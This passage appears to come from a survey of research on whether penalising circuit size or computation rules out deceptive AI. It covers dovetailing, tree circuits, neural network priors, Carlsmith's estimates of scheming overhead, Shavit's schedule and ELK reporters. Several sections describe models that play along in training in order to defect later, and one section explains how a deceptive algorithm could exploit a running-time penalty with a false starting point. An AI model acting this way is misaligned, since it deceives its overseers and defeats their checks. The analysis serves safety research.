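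He explored this with dovetailing, a simple way to search through programs when some of them run forever. In each round, the search adds the next program from a list ordered by length, then runs every program added so far for one step. It stops when a program finishes and fits the data. A program at position p that needs t steps finishes in round p + t − 1. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so p grows exponentially with length. The search therefore selects the program that fits the data and has the lowest total of running time plus roughly the exponential of its length.

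Suppose that only three programs on the list ever finish, and that all three fit the data.

| Program | Length in bits | Position on the list | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 20 | 2 |

Adding more programs per round, or running each one for more steps, changes the weights in the sum.

| In each round | A, B and C finish in rounds | Program returned | Steps run in total |
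|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 program, run each for 1 step | 22, 13, 21 | B | 86 |
| Add 1 program, run each for 5 steps | 6, 9, 20 | A | 90 |
| Add 5 programs, run each for 1 step | 20, 7, 5 | C | 70 |

Extra steps favor short programs, and extra additions favor fast ones. Under another schedule, each program's share of the time halves with every extra bit of length, and the search roughly minimises running time multiplied by 2 to the power of the program's length. This is the measure behind the original speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2000 and Demski later tried to use against daemons.

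To test for forwarding, we have to treat the dovetailing search as a program with its own length and running time. Lucassen varied only the two numbers in the schedule. Their ratio determines the weights, and storing a ratio a/b in lowest terms takes about log₂ a + log₂ b bits. The ratio 1/1 takes 0 bits and 3/2 takes 2.6, but 50/49 takes 11.3, even though it is almost equal to 1/1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore add many bits to the search's description.

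Running time is just as erratic. In the example, an outer preference for speed alone selects the search that adds five programs per round, because it takes 70 steps. That search also gives the most weight to speed, so the outer preference appears to carry over to the inner search. But if C needed three steps instead of two, the same search would take 95 steps, and the outer preference would select the evenly weighted search, which takes 86.

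Lucassen reached no general conclusion, but he expected this kind of jumpiness. Only certain programs fit the data, so a search can't find every mix of speed and simplicity, and the available programs probably change from one level of search to the next. He also doubted that a strong preference for speed would select dovetailing at all, because dovetailing uses no information about the problem. Dovetailing is especially ill-suited to circuits, because a circuit can't keep adding programs until one finishes. It would need gates for a fixed number of rounds, enough for the hardest input it has to solve.

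### Circuits that can't reuse a result

Lucassen next tried to constrain the parts of a circuit as well as the whole. If the smallest circuit for several jobs were the smallest circuit for each job, placed side by side, Hubinger's argument would fail at its first step. This doesn't hold in general because the jobs can share gates, so Lucassen considered circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one place, though inputs can still go to any number of gates. Such a circuit has the shape of a tree, and minimising it amounts to finding the shortest Boolean expression.

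In the one-bit adder, for example, the gate for a AND b supplies the carry and also feeds the NOT gate that helps compute the sum. A tree can't use one gate's output in two places, so it has to compute a AND b twice, and the adder grows from four gates to five.

The penalty grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Adding two ten-bit numbers takes about 50 gates in an ordinary circuit. A tree needs at least 119, because each of the eleven output bits needs its own gates and most output bits depend on many input bits. For thousand-bit numbers, an ordinary circuit takes about 5,000 gates and a tree takes more than a million.

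Lucassen sketched an argument that trees forward minimality. A tree that solves several tasks has to contain a separate tree for each, because it can't share gates between them. If any of these trees were larger than necessary, the whole would be too. This works if every run must produce an answer for every task. But Hubinger's combined task requires an answer to only one task per run, and there the argument fails. The earlier circuit for three hidden rules,

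(a AND q1) XOR (b AND q2),

is already a tree. It uses the same three gates for every rule, although a circuit for "the first bit" alone needs no gates. A tree can't send one result to two places, but it can use the same gates for different tasks on different runs.

Trees also discourage inner search because they can't reuse a result. A tree that searches for a policy and uses it in a thousand places would need a thousand copies of the search. But the ban on reuse penalises almost every other useful computation too.

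A reader suggested keeping ordinary circuits but penalising each by the size of the tree it would become if every shared part were duplicated. This size is easy to calculate without building the tree, since each gate counts for 1 plus the expanded sizes of the gates it reads. The model could then reuse its results when it runs, but the penalty would be as harsh as before. For example, a circuit of 60 gates in 30 layers of two, where each gate reads both gates in the layer below, would expand to about two billion gates.

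*Musings on the Speed Prior* sets three conditions for a useful prior: it should favor good models over bad ones, be competitive to implement, and favor models that generalize well. Lucassen had serious doubts that a preference for small trees would meet the last two. A tree that considers more hypotheses is always larger, so he expected the preference to favor lookup tables and perhaps rule out generalization altogether.

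### Where a search spends its time

Lucassen then looked at why the fastest search doesn't return the fastest algorithm. He broke down the running time r of a search as

r = n(m + f + l) + f*,

where n is the number of candidates, m is the time to generate one, f is the time to run it as a test, l is the time to score the result, and f* is the time to run the chosen algorithm on the real problem. A typical candidate takes about as long to run as the chosen one, so f is close to f*. But the search runs n candidates, and n is usually very large.

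With a million candidates, let m and l be 100 steps each, and let f and f* be 1,000 each. The search takes about 1.2 billion steps, and f* accounts for less than a millionth of them. A penalty on r therefore puts pressure on the average speed of the candidates, because f is counted a million times, but almost none on the speed of the winning algorithm.

One remedy is to penalize testing less. Developers could give the model a tool that runs any program on a training set they have chosen and returns its overall score. The penalty would count only a fraction of the computation inside the tool, so f* would become a larger share of the total. The tool must not return answers to individual problems, or the model could also use it to run the chosen algorithm at a reduced penalty. The penalty must still count some of the tool's computation, because a program submitted for testing might contain another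 search, which would otherwise escape the penalty entirely. Lucassen proposed applying the reduction again at each level.

Lucassen saw several problems with this. The model might encode unrelated computations as test programs to reduce its penalty. Developers would also need a training set for every subproblem the model might search on, which is hard to provide when a task has no obvious parts. And even if the tool's steps aren't counted, the example still needs 100 million steps to generate candidates and 1,000 to run the winner. The penalty would then favor algorithms that are quick to generate. He thought this looked a lot like a preference for simplicity, and so might be worse than having no tool.

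### Making the search explicit

His last proposal was to have the model output its learning algorithms instead of running them internally. The model has two outputs. If the first is 0, the second is an answer to the problem. If the first is 1, the model runs again, and developers treat the second output of that run as a learning algorithm. They give the original problem to this algorithm, which can also either answer it or produce another algorithm. This repeats until an algorithm gives an answer, and only that algorithm's running time counts toward the penalty. The running time of a search hidden inside the model would count in full, so the penalty favors outputting the learning algorithm instead.

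It isn't clear what input the model should get when it produces the learning algorithm. If it sees the original problem again, it can solve the problem then and return a program that prints the answer. That program runs almost instantly, and the penalty doesn't count the work of solving the problem. If the input contains no information about the problem, the model has no basis for choosing a suitable algorithm. Lucassen wanted an input between these extremes but didn't know what it would be.

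Ignoring the earlier stages also lets them use unlimited computation, which Christiano originally blamed for daemons. A daemon with plenty of time could design a fast, harmful program, much like the treacherous rocket in Taylor's example.

Lucassen considered putting a weak penalty on the earlier stages, but a penalty on computation favors considering fewer candidates, which might leave out the fast algorithms. This suggested to him an easier version of forwarding. The earlier stages would only have to keep the fastest algorithms among the candidates, without favoring them, so that the penalty on the last stage could select one.

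### Guarantees for the parts of a circuit

The same difficulty appears if we treat a circuit as a collection of parts. Lucassen described a limit on size as an average-case guarantee. If a circuit has 100 parts and a million gates, the parts average 10,000 gates each, but one part can have 50,000 if the others average slightly under 10,000. He worried that deception in just one small part could cause an irreversible error.

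Exact minimality also guarantees that every block of gates is as small as possible for the function it computes on the values that reach it on the support, as long as no path leaves the block and then re-enters it. If a smaller block gave the same outputs for those values, we could swap it in and get a smaller circuit.

This guarantee doesn't cover the policies the circuit learns, because they have no gates of their own. Replacing one with a shorter or faster policy would change the values on the wires without removing any gates.

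A limit on depth constrains only the worst case, and Lucassen considered it even less useful. Suppose one task needs 1,000 layers of gates and the rest need only ten. The limit has to be at least 1,000, so the parts that handle the easy tasks can each use 990 more layers than they need, with any number of gates in every layer.

### A preference that reproduces itself

Lucassen also asked whether one could prove that a forwarding preference exists without finding one. He imagined a map that takes an outer preference, finds the search algorithm that scores best under it, and returns the preference that algorithm uses internally. A forwarding preference is a fixed point of this map, meaning the map returns it unchanged.

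The best-known theorems that guarantee fixed points require a continuous map, where a small enough change in the input changes the output only slightly. Lucassen expected his map to be discontinuous because it picks the single best search algorithm, and a tiny change in the outer preference can make a completely different algorithm the best.

In a simplified example, a preference gives weight w to speed and the remaining weight to short descriptions. Suppose that when w is below 0.5, the best search gives speed a weight of 0.8 in its own choices. When w is above 0.5, a different search is best, and it gives speed a weight of 0.2. The two tie at 0.5. The search's own weight on speed, its inner weight, therefore never equals w. If the inner weight fell continuously from 0.8 to 0.2 as w rose from 0 to 1, it would equal w at some point, but here it jumps from 0.8 to 0.2 at w = 0.5. Choosing between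 the tied searches with a coin flip gives an average inner weight of 0.5, but any actual circuit would still use either 0.8 or 0.2.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* mentions a theorem of Alfred Tarski that allows jumps but requires the map to preserve order. In the one-number example, this means a greater outer weight on speed never leads to a smaller inner weight on it. The survey found no way to set up a suitable ordering for searches over algorithms. Lucassen's starting point suggests that the map may reverse the order, since selecting for speed tends to produce searches for simple programs, while selecting for simplicity tends to produce searches that also value speed.

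Proving that a fixed point exists might not help much. A search that accepts only exact copies of itself is a fixed point, because it reproduces its preference perfectly, but it never solves a problem. A useful theorem would have to show that some fixed point also performs well and disfavors deception.

### Penalising only the last algorithm

The survey's author tried to avoid the need for a fixed point by proposing a penalty on only the running time of the last algorithm in a search, the one whose answer the model gives. For a model that doesn't search, this is the same as an ordinary penalty on running time. The survey, from December 2022, is the latest post devoted to forwarding among the dozens that link to *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*.

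To apply the penalty, developers have to know when the last algorithm started. The proposal is to pause training and retrain copies of the model on the same problem with less time. Each copy must give its best answer that differs from the original one. The time limit is first one step shorter than the original run, then two, four, eight and so on. A shorter limit interrupts the last algorithm, so the copy has to give a worse answer. When the limit reaches the point where that algorithm started, the answer should change again. If the run takes a million steps and the last algorithm started after 999,000, the penalty counts only the last 1,000.

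Finding this point would take about eleven rounds of retraining for a single problem, and developers would have to repeat the process throughout training. Retraining might also change how the copy searches, so developers could learn little about the original from the copy's time limits. If the model runs many programs in parallel, as in dovetailing, the last algorithm has no clear starting point.

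A deceptive algorithm could exploit the method by planning first and then writing a short program to finish the job. The short program would serve as a false starting point, so the penalty would cover only that program. The survey's author considered varying the time limits at random to expose this, but he didn't want safety to depend on outwitting a model that might be deceptive.

He also described a failed attempt to solve the problem through the choice of training tasks. A model would train on both whole mazes and mazes with part of the route filled in. The partly solved mazes might teach it quick methods that it could combine to solve a whole maze without searching for an algorithm. But it could instead learn to use those methods only on partly solved mazes and still run a full search on whole ones. On unfamiliar tasks, it might have no quick methods to combine.

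The survey also warns that a practical training method that seems to find minimal circuits every time may not really do so, since a method that could would threaten cryptography. Training could instead aim for algorithms that are close to the fastest, but whether that rules out deceptive ones depends on how much slower the fastest deceptive algorithm is. If the fastest honest algorithm takes 1,000 steps and the fastest deceptive one takes 1,010, a method that only gets within 5% of the minimum could select either.

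## Does training a neural network resemble a search for the smallest circuit?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against a common reason for expecting deceptive AI systems, which is that a huge variety of goals would lead a system to perform well in training for its own purposes, while an honest system must have one of a much narrower range. In the discussion that followed, Hubinger wrote that finding a prior that rules out deception seemed out of reach, and that he no longer thought a circuit prior might do it. Belrose replied that circuit priors don't apply to neural networks in any case, because deep learning searches over the parameters of "an arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size, and runtime" and so never compares circuits of different sizes.

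### A machine of fixed size

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers choose the arrangement of layers beforehand, and training does not change it. Hubinger answered that it is "trivially easy" to restrict the theory to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. Belrose asked for an example.

In a simple example, a machine has 100 gates with fixed wiring, and we can choose only the type of each gate, out of 16 types. Suppose a design works whenever k particular gates have the right types, whatever the other gates do. Then 16^(100 − k) of the 16^100 possible settings contain that design, which is a fraction of 16^−k. A design that needs one more gate is 16 times rarer. Picking settings at random and keeping those that fit the data therefore favors designs that need few gates, even though the machine always has 100.

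*Deep learning as program synthesis* compares a network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The architecture corresponds to the grid and the weights to the configuration.

Circuit priors can therefore still be relevant even though a network's size is fixed. Belrose's stronger point is that researchers can study the biases of real networks directly. Random initial weights make some functions more likely than others, and very wide networks favor functions that vary slowly with the input. Belrose thought this bias counts against deception. Hubinger thought nobody understood real weights well enough to count their settings, so he used the most realistic prior he could reason about, such as a circuit prior.

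Counting weight settings can also support Christiano's intuition. A commenter on Carlsmith's report about deceptive AI imagined an image generator that first draws a llama internally, deletes it, and then draws the picture the user asked for. There are many possible llamas, but few weight settings produce any of them, because the extra drawing requires many weights to have particular values. Likewise, few settings should produce a network that first reasons from some goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training.

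Hubinger replied that this reasoning may save the network from storing what training rewards. Shavit's honest and simple deceptive designs differ by the same tradeoff, and which one training favors depends on how it weighs storage against computation.

### What training penalizes

Every gate adds to the size of a Boolean circuit, but an ordinary neural network has a fixed amount of computation per pass, and leaving some of it unused has no benefit. A network needs some weights to compute which behavior training rewards, but the time this takes adds no penalty if there are layers to spare.

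Networks also reuse the same weights in many places. A nine-weight filter that detects edges in a million-pixel image performs about nine million multiplications. A circuit needs separate gates for each multiplication, but a penalty on weights counts only the nine weights. Both differences make training less like a search for small circuits and more like a search for short programs.

The usual penalty is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. It favors a small weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size. Several recent results connect such norms to older measures of complexity.

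*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) comes closest to Christiano's setting. It studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Jacot scores a network by roughly the sum of the absolute values of its weights, each multiplied by how strongly it affects the output. If the score is low, we can remove most of the connections without changing the output much, so a small circuit can approximate the network. We can also turn a small circuit into a network with a low score.

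The result concerns functions so hard to approximate that halving the error can take more than four times as many gates. The sum of such functions isn't much harder to compute than the functions themselves. This makes the minimum circuit size problem roughly convex, or bowl-shaped, and gradient descent handles such problems well. Jacot therefore suggests that training may approximately solve it, though it otherwise seems to require brute force.

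The match is loose, however, because going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing the score guarantees only a circuit of about a million, and the extra gates could easily hold a daemon. Ordinary weight decay also penalizes a different score from Jacot's, and proving that gradient descent gets close to the minimum is still a goal for future work.

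Weight sharing leads to a different result. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly until they finish, and whose weights can take only a fixed set of values. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function. As K grows, the smallest weight norm of a network that computes the function becomes proportional to

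K / log₂ K.

The logarithm appears because most of the information is in *which* weights are nonzero, and specifying one weight's position takes about log₂ K bits. A million-bit program corresponds to roughly 50,000 nonzero weights.

Running time doesn't appear in this formula, so minimizing the norm of a looped network amounts to looking for the shortest program, which is the preference Christiano originally worried about. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer also run the same weights many times, and Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped designs that can run any program. But the theorem describes only the networks with the smallest norm and doesn't show that training finds them. Musat also found that choosing the weights independently at random doesn't reproduce a preference for short programs.

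Networks with two layers and discrete weights correspond to another measure, the length of a formula written as a single OR of several ANDs. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, match these networks one to one with such formulas. Mingard's thesis, *Generalisation and optimisation in neural networks* (2025), adds that the smallest weight norm corresponds to the length of the shortest such formula, and that weight decay penalizes this length. But this length can differ greatly from gate count. The parity of 20 bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, takes only 19 XOR gates but needs 524,288 ANDs when written as an OR of ANDs.

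A preference for small weights can mean a preference for small circuits, short programs or short formulas, depending on the architecture. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem whether deep learning minimizes any precise notion of complexity, and if so, which one.

### Small circuits that training misses

Parity also shows that a function can have a small circuit and still be very hard to learn. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a depth-three network can compute the parity of n bits with a number of connections proportional to n.

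Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and fully connected networks on parities in which only half of the input bits count. With 20 input bits, computing the parity takes nine XOR gates, but there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten bits that count. With 40 input bits, it takes 19 gates, and the number of choices rises to about 138 billion. Finding nine of the ten bits doesn't help, because their parity matches the answer only half the time. A gradual search therefore gets almost no sign that it is close.

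Larger parities were harder to learn. The transformers learned complex parities poorly even with large amounts of data and many training steps, while the plain networks improved steadily with more data. The transformers were less affected by wrong labels, which Paren attributes to a stronger bias toward simple functions.

For transformers, "simple" often means low sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has some input at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Functions without such an input should be very hard to learn in a way that generalizes. One example is FIRST, which returns the first bit. Its smallest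 circuit is a wire with no gates, yet the theory predicts that transformers effectively can't learn it. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) finds that the bias toward low sensitivity can also keep transformers from learning the correct function when their inputs are noisy.

These functions were picked to be awkward, and Paren points out that measures of simplicity probably agree much more closely on ordinary tasks. Still, training doesn't rank functions by their gate counts.

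One alternative is to ask how often a function appears when the weights are random. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, combined this frequency with a measure of how well each function fits the data. This combination accurately predicted which Boolean functions networks would learn in training. According to Mingard's thesis, the frequency of a function with description length K is at most about 2^(−aK). The number a is 1 for some initial weights and smaller for others. Ten more bits of description therefore lower the limit by a factor of 1,024 when a is 1, but only by a factor of 32 when a is 0.5.

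*Deep layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* finds a similar bias in random layered logic networks, which become exponentially biased toward simple functions as they get deeper. The proposed reason is that their rules are irreversible. If one layer gives the same values for two different inputs, every later layer does too.

But a simple function can come from a complicated mechanism. A random machine with 50 layers may always output 0, a function that needs no gates, while all of its gates keep switching. Inner optimizers are defined by their mechanism, so we can't infer from a bias toward simple functions whether training removes them. Hubinger made a related point in 2024, insisting on counting algorithms instead of functions. One reply was that it isn't clear what a network's "algorithm" is.

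Some evidence also comes from the mechanisms that networks learn. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after division by 113. It trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorized their answers and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, it switched to a method based on trigonometry that also worked on the other pairs. Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so something besides accuracy favored the second. Weight decay alone can cause such a switch, according to Musat. The switch is the closest trained networks come to Christiano's deletion argument, since a compact mechanism replaced a larger one that did the same job in training. But it eliminated thousands of stored answers, while removing a daemon might save very little.

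### How large must the saving be?

An exact search for the smallest circuit rules out any daemon that adds even one gate. Training takes noisy steps and stops after a limited time, so a difference that small may not affect the result.

*Scheming AIs* estimates how much computation a network might use for deception. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that takes at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a deceptive network uses ten of those steps to decide to do well in training, that takes up about 0.1% of the computation it could otherwise use for the task.

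Carlsmith weighs this against the saving from a simpler goal. Suppose a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or 0.0001% of the network. The saving should be even smaller, because a deceptive network also has to understand honesty, and an honest one only needs a way to point to that concept. *Scheming AIs* estimates that, with 2^50 concepts to choose from, this pointer would need at most about 50 more weights than a pointer to a simpler goal.

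Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more than the simpler goal, and that this favors honest networks. But he thinks both effects could easily be negligible compared with those of choices such as when to stop training. He adds that a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or remember the conclusion instead of deriving it again.

Losing 0.1% of the computation could also reduce performance by much less than 0.1%. Jacot cites an estimate that the error of language models falls in proportion to N^−0.095, where N is the amount of data. If error depended on computation in the same way, it would rise by only about 0.01%. If the network had spare layers, it might not rise at all.

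The extra reasoning could take much more than ten steps if the network also has to check whether it can safely defect. Carlsmith expects this check to be harder than deciding to play along, especially when people keep setting traps. The check may also be needed on every input, while the decision to play along could be stored.

Weak pressure can still have a large effect if it always acts in the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay rate of 0.1, weight decay shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000 at each step. A weight that doesn't affect the training results then halves about every 69,000 steps. Belrose has described this as "use it or lose it". Weight decay should gradually remove a separate mechanism for defecting that never does anything in training.

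The reasoning that leads a daemon to perform well is different, because the network's performance depends on it. If the weights that implement this reasoning shrank, the network would do worse, and training would restore them. To remove the reasoning, training would have to store its conclusion while the reasoning was still in place. Carlsmith suggests that once a network has stored the conclusion "do well in training", gradient descent might keep it and remove the goal that produced it. Training would then perform the deletion that the deletion argument describes. But parity shows that training can fail to reach a smaller circuit even when one exists.

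### Does selecting for speed generalize badly?

Developers could make the pressure stronger, but Hubinger argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a heavy preference for speed may produce models that generalize badly. He gives the example of bouncing spheres that collide mainly with close neighbors during training. Checking every pair of 100 spheres for collisions takes 4,950 checks, while checking only neighboring pairs takes 300 if each sphere has six neighbors. A preference for short programs favors checking every pair, because listing exceptions makes the program longer. A preference for speed favors checking only the neighboring pairs, which stops working once the spheres mix.

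Loops raise the same problem. If no training example needs more than twelve repetitions of a step, a fast program can replace the loop with twelve copies of that step, but it will then fail on any input that needs more.

Hubinger also gives counterarguments. Enough mixing in the training data would make the fast model learn distant collisions too. Nobody can implement an exact preference for the shortest program, so it isn't a fair standard of comparison. The human brain has a lot of memory but runs slowly, and it seems to favor stored knowledge over long computations, yet people generalize well. Fundamental physics suggests the opposite, since its laws fit on a page but are extremely slow to simulate.

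His more direct evidence is double descent. As developers make a network larger, its errors on new data first fall and then rise, reaching a peak at about the size where it can just fit all the training data. Beyond that size, the errors fall again. Polynomials illustrate why. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through ten points in only one way, often with wild swings between them. One with a hundred coefficients can do so in many ways, some of them smooth. Hubinger treated a network's size as a measure of its speed, since larger networks need more computation. Selecting the fastest network that fits the data then means selecting one at the peak, where errors on new data are highest.

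A commenter objected that these experiments vary a network's width, not its speed, since networks of the same depth take about the same time to run. This is a good objection if speed means depth, but the number of gates depends on width. Doubling the width of fully connected layers roughly quadruples the number of multiplications. So the objection doesn't answer Hubinger's argument when the preference is for small circuits.

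Hubinger had already made an exception for depth in the post. Scaling experiments show that networks with very different width-to-depth ratios can perform equally well, so developers could penalize depth heavily without losing much performance. But they would then have to give up circuit size and average running time as the measures to minimize.

Double descent has a more basic limitation as evidence about minimal circuits. The peak marks the smallest network of a given design that *training* can fit to the data, and a much smaller circuit may exist that training can't find. Musat notes that early attempts to improve generalization by using fewer weights were less effective than keeping the weights small. A large network with small weights can have low complexity in the sense of Jacot's or Musat's theorem, so double descent is stronger evidence against limiting the number of available weights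 than against favoring low complexity.

A truly small circuit that fits enough data should in fact generalize well to inputs of the same kind. Jacot uses the fact that there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates. By a standard bound, if there are M candidates and one of them fits N random examples perfectly, then with 99% confidence its error rate is at most

(ln M + ln 100) / N.

For circuits of 1,000 gates, ln M is about 14,900, so 1.5 million examples are enough to bring the error rate below 1%. The bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the examples. If only neighboring spheres collided in the examples, the bound wouldn't cover the circuit's behavior once the spheres mix.

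## What would an answer change for training that penalises size or computation?

Training only approximates a search for the smallest circuit, so a theorem about minimal circuits would not apply directly to a trained network. It could still help developers decide whether, and how hard, to push toward smaller and faster models, and what else to check.

### What each answer would mean

A proof might show that no minimal circuit is deceptive, in the narrow sense of performing well only to be selected. Developers would then know that a size penalty pushes training toward a circuit that is safe in this sense, but not how close to the minimum they have to get. A more useful theorem would also establish how much larger than the minimum every deceptive circuit must be.

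Such a proof would leave other problems in place. The smallest circuit could still seek sweetness instead of nourishment, so developers would need training data that separates the two. The circuit would also leave out any alarm that never goes off in training, so developers who wanted one would have to put it in a separate system that the penalty doesn't cover.

Minimal circuits might instead be deceptive only through what they learn during a run. A size penalty would then still be useful for systems that do the same job every time, such as recognizing a fixed set of birds. Language models learn from their input, so their developers would also have to control that learning. They could run the learning as a separate step and choose among its results themselves, or look for a preference that forwards, which nobody has found.

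If a minimal circuit can be deceptive directly, no penalty on size, however strong, is enough to rule out deception. The penalty might still be worth having, because a single counterexample could depend on an odd task, such as Kosoy's game against an opponent who chooses the data, and deception could still be rarer among small circuits than among large ones. Developers would learn most from how the deceptive circuit stayed minimal. If it did so by using the same gates for deception and useful work, they might do better to discourage such sharing, which a penalty on size encourages.

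Without settling the question, Hubinger wrote in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that favouring fast computation probably makes models safer overall, but may make them less competitive. He was unsure whether this was the best way to give up performance for safety (the "alignment tax").

### Starting with little thinking time

Yonadav Shavit's proposal relies on a favorable answer for running time. In *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, he describes a training schedule for networks that run their layers a chosen number of times before each action. Developers first train the network with a few repetitions. If it doesn't perform well, they allow slightly more and train again, until it does.

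Shavit expects training to find the simplest program that can do the task within the current limit. His simple deceptive design is shorter than the honest one but slower because of its extra reasoning about training. As the limit rises, the honest design should fit first, and training should end there.

This works only if each increase is small enough. Suppose the honest design needs 40 repetitions and the deceptive one needs 55. If developers start at 10 and add 10 each time, they stop at 40, where only the honest design fits. If they add 25 each time, they go from 10 to 35 to 60, where both designs fit and the preference for simplicity favors the deceptive one. Shavit had no estimate of the deceptive design's extra time, but he thought researchers could measure something similar in the models of 2022, namely how long an inner optimizer takes to rederive a fact that it could have stored.

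The network may have spare repetitions on easy inputs, but these aren't enough for the simple deceptive design to work, because it has to pass the hard inputs too. It could skip its reasoning on hard inputs if it stored the honest routine for them, but then it would no longer be the shorter program.

The schedule also requires that the network keep no memory between episodes except its weights, because it could otherwise do the deceptive reasoning once and reuse the result. Shavit recommends that the field avoid such memory. A system that keeps notes from one job to the next doesn't meet his condition.

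The schedule should appeal to developers because, with a fixed budget, halving the repetitions per action roughly doubles the number of actions the network can practice. Too little thinking time may hurt generalization, as Hubinger feared, but Shavit believed a moderate limit would do little harm.

Even if the schedule works, it blocks only one route to deception. A network might still pick up an unintended goal early in training, before it understands that it is being trained, and protect that goal afterwards. Shavit calls this path dependence. If it were the only remaining route, developers could concentrate on the early period, when the network can't yet deceive anyone, which he considers a much more tractable problem.

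### Getting a model to report what it knows

A penalty on computation might also help people get honest answers out of a model. In 2021, Christiano and two colleagues described the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show. Its internal values may encode the fact that the diamond is gone even when thieves have fooled the cameras. The owners therefore train another network, the reporter, to read those values and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

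Two very different reporters do equally well in this training. A translator finds the predictor's internal representation of the diamond and reads the answer from it. An imitator predicts what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ when the footage is misleading enough to fool a person.

The imitator seems to need more computation than the translator. It has to reason with a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question, while the translator can look up a conclusion that the predictor has already reached. Christiano and his colleagues therefore considered penalising the reporter's computation. But looking up a conclusion can also take a lot of computation. If the predictor represents the vault as 10^13 interacting parts, it may take a long calculation to get from those parts to "the diamond". This calculation grows with the predictor, while the human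 picture of the world stays the same size.

Training could still favour the translator if the imitator's reasoning is too hard ever to finish. The imitator would then need more and more computation to get a few more answers right, while the translator would get them by reusing the predictor's work. The training questions must be very hard for the imitator, yet people must know the answers. Questions that neither reporter can answer, such as what an encrypted message says, don't help. Switching to the translator must also be a better use of extra computation than any way of improving the imitator. Christiano and his colleagues couldn't rule out a set of questions that meets these conditions, and they found penalising computation much more promising than penalising the reporter's complexity.

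Hubinger was more skeptical. Developers would have to combine the penalty with a preference for simplicity to avoid a lookup table, but that preference could favor the imitator, because the translator may be far more complex. He had found many extra terms that help the translator, but none that solves the problem when the translator can be arbitrarily complex.

Developers could also ask the reporter many related questions and penalize contradictions, which should make imitation harder. But avoiding contradictions may take little extra size or computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the observations. All its answers about a scene could then describe that same world. Where imitation is much simpler and faster than translation, this method is too.

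### A bonus for needing the whole predictor

In 2022, Hubinger and Kate Woolverton tried to give the translator a further advantage with a preference they called the circuit distillation prior. It uses the fact that an imitator would work with any predictor that contains a model of a person, while a translator depends on the details of a particular predictor.

Write M for the predictor, f for a reporter and c for the number of gates in a circuit. Let m(f) be the size of the smallest predictor with which f would still answer the training questions correctly. An ordinary circuit prior ranks reporters by c(f) alone. The new prior adds the information still needed to pin down M, given that f works with it. Treating each gate as one bit, this is roughly c(M) − m(f), so the total is

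c(f) + c(M) − m(f).

The translator, f₊, does almost none of the reasoning itself. Hubinger and Woolverton therefore assume that it needs the whole predictor, so m(f₊) = c(M). The imitator, f₋, needs only H, the part of the predictor that models people, so m(f₋) = c(H). The translator has the lower total if

c(f₊) < c(f₋) + c(M) − c(H).

Under the ordinary prior, it would need c(f₊) < c(f₋). The gain is therefore c(M) − c(H), the size of everything in the predictor except its model of people.

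For example, suppose the predictor has 1,000 gates, 200 of which model people. The imitator takes 900 gates and the translator 1,500. The ordinary prior favors the imitator. The new prior favors the translator, whose total is 1,500 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,500, while the imitator's is 900 + 1,000 − 200 = 1,700. But if the translator takes 1,800 gates, its total is 1,800, which is more than the imitator's, so the new prior favors the imitator. The bonus can't exceed the size of the predictor, and the translator may be larger than the imitator by more than that.

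An imitator might also get the bonus if it didn't work with any other predictor. It could store a copy of some of the predictor's gates and output garbage if they don't match. Each stored gate raises m(f) by one, but checking it adds at least one gate to the reporter, so the total doesn't fall. A small test that recognizes the whole predictor from a small part of it would be more dangerous. If such a test took 100 gates, the imitator's total would be 900 + 100 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, below the translator's 1,500. Hubinger and Woolverton thought such a test would be hard to build, because it would have to constrain gates it doesn't check, but they couldn't rule it out.

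Their assumption that the translator needs the whole predictor is also doubtful. If all the training questions are about the diamond, the translator should work just as well with a predictor that doesn't model the weather outside. The gain is then limited to the parts of the predictor needed to answer the questions, so the assumption holds only if the questions cover nearly everything the predictor models.

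Calculating m(f) exactly would mean finding another smallest circuit. Hubinger and Woolverton suggested starting from distillation, in which developers train one model to copy another, but they did not work out a training method. Even a reporter that translates faithfully doesn't make the predictor safe, because if the predictor contains a daemon, the reporter can at best help people detect it.

### Networks with few connections

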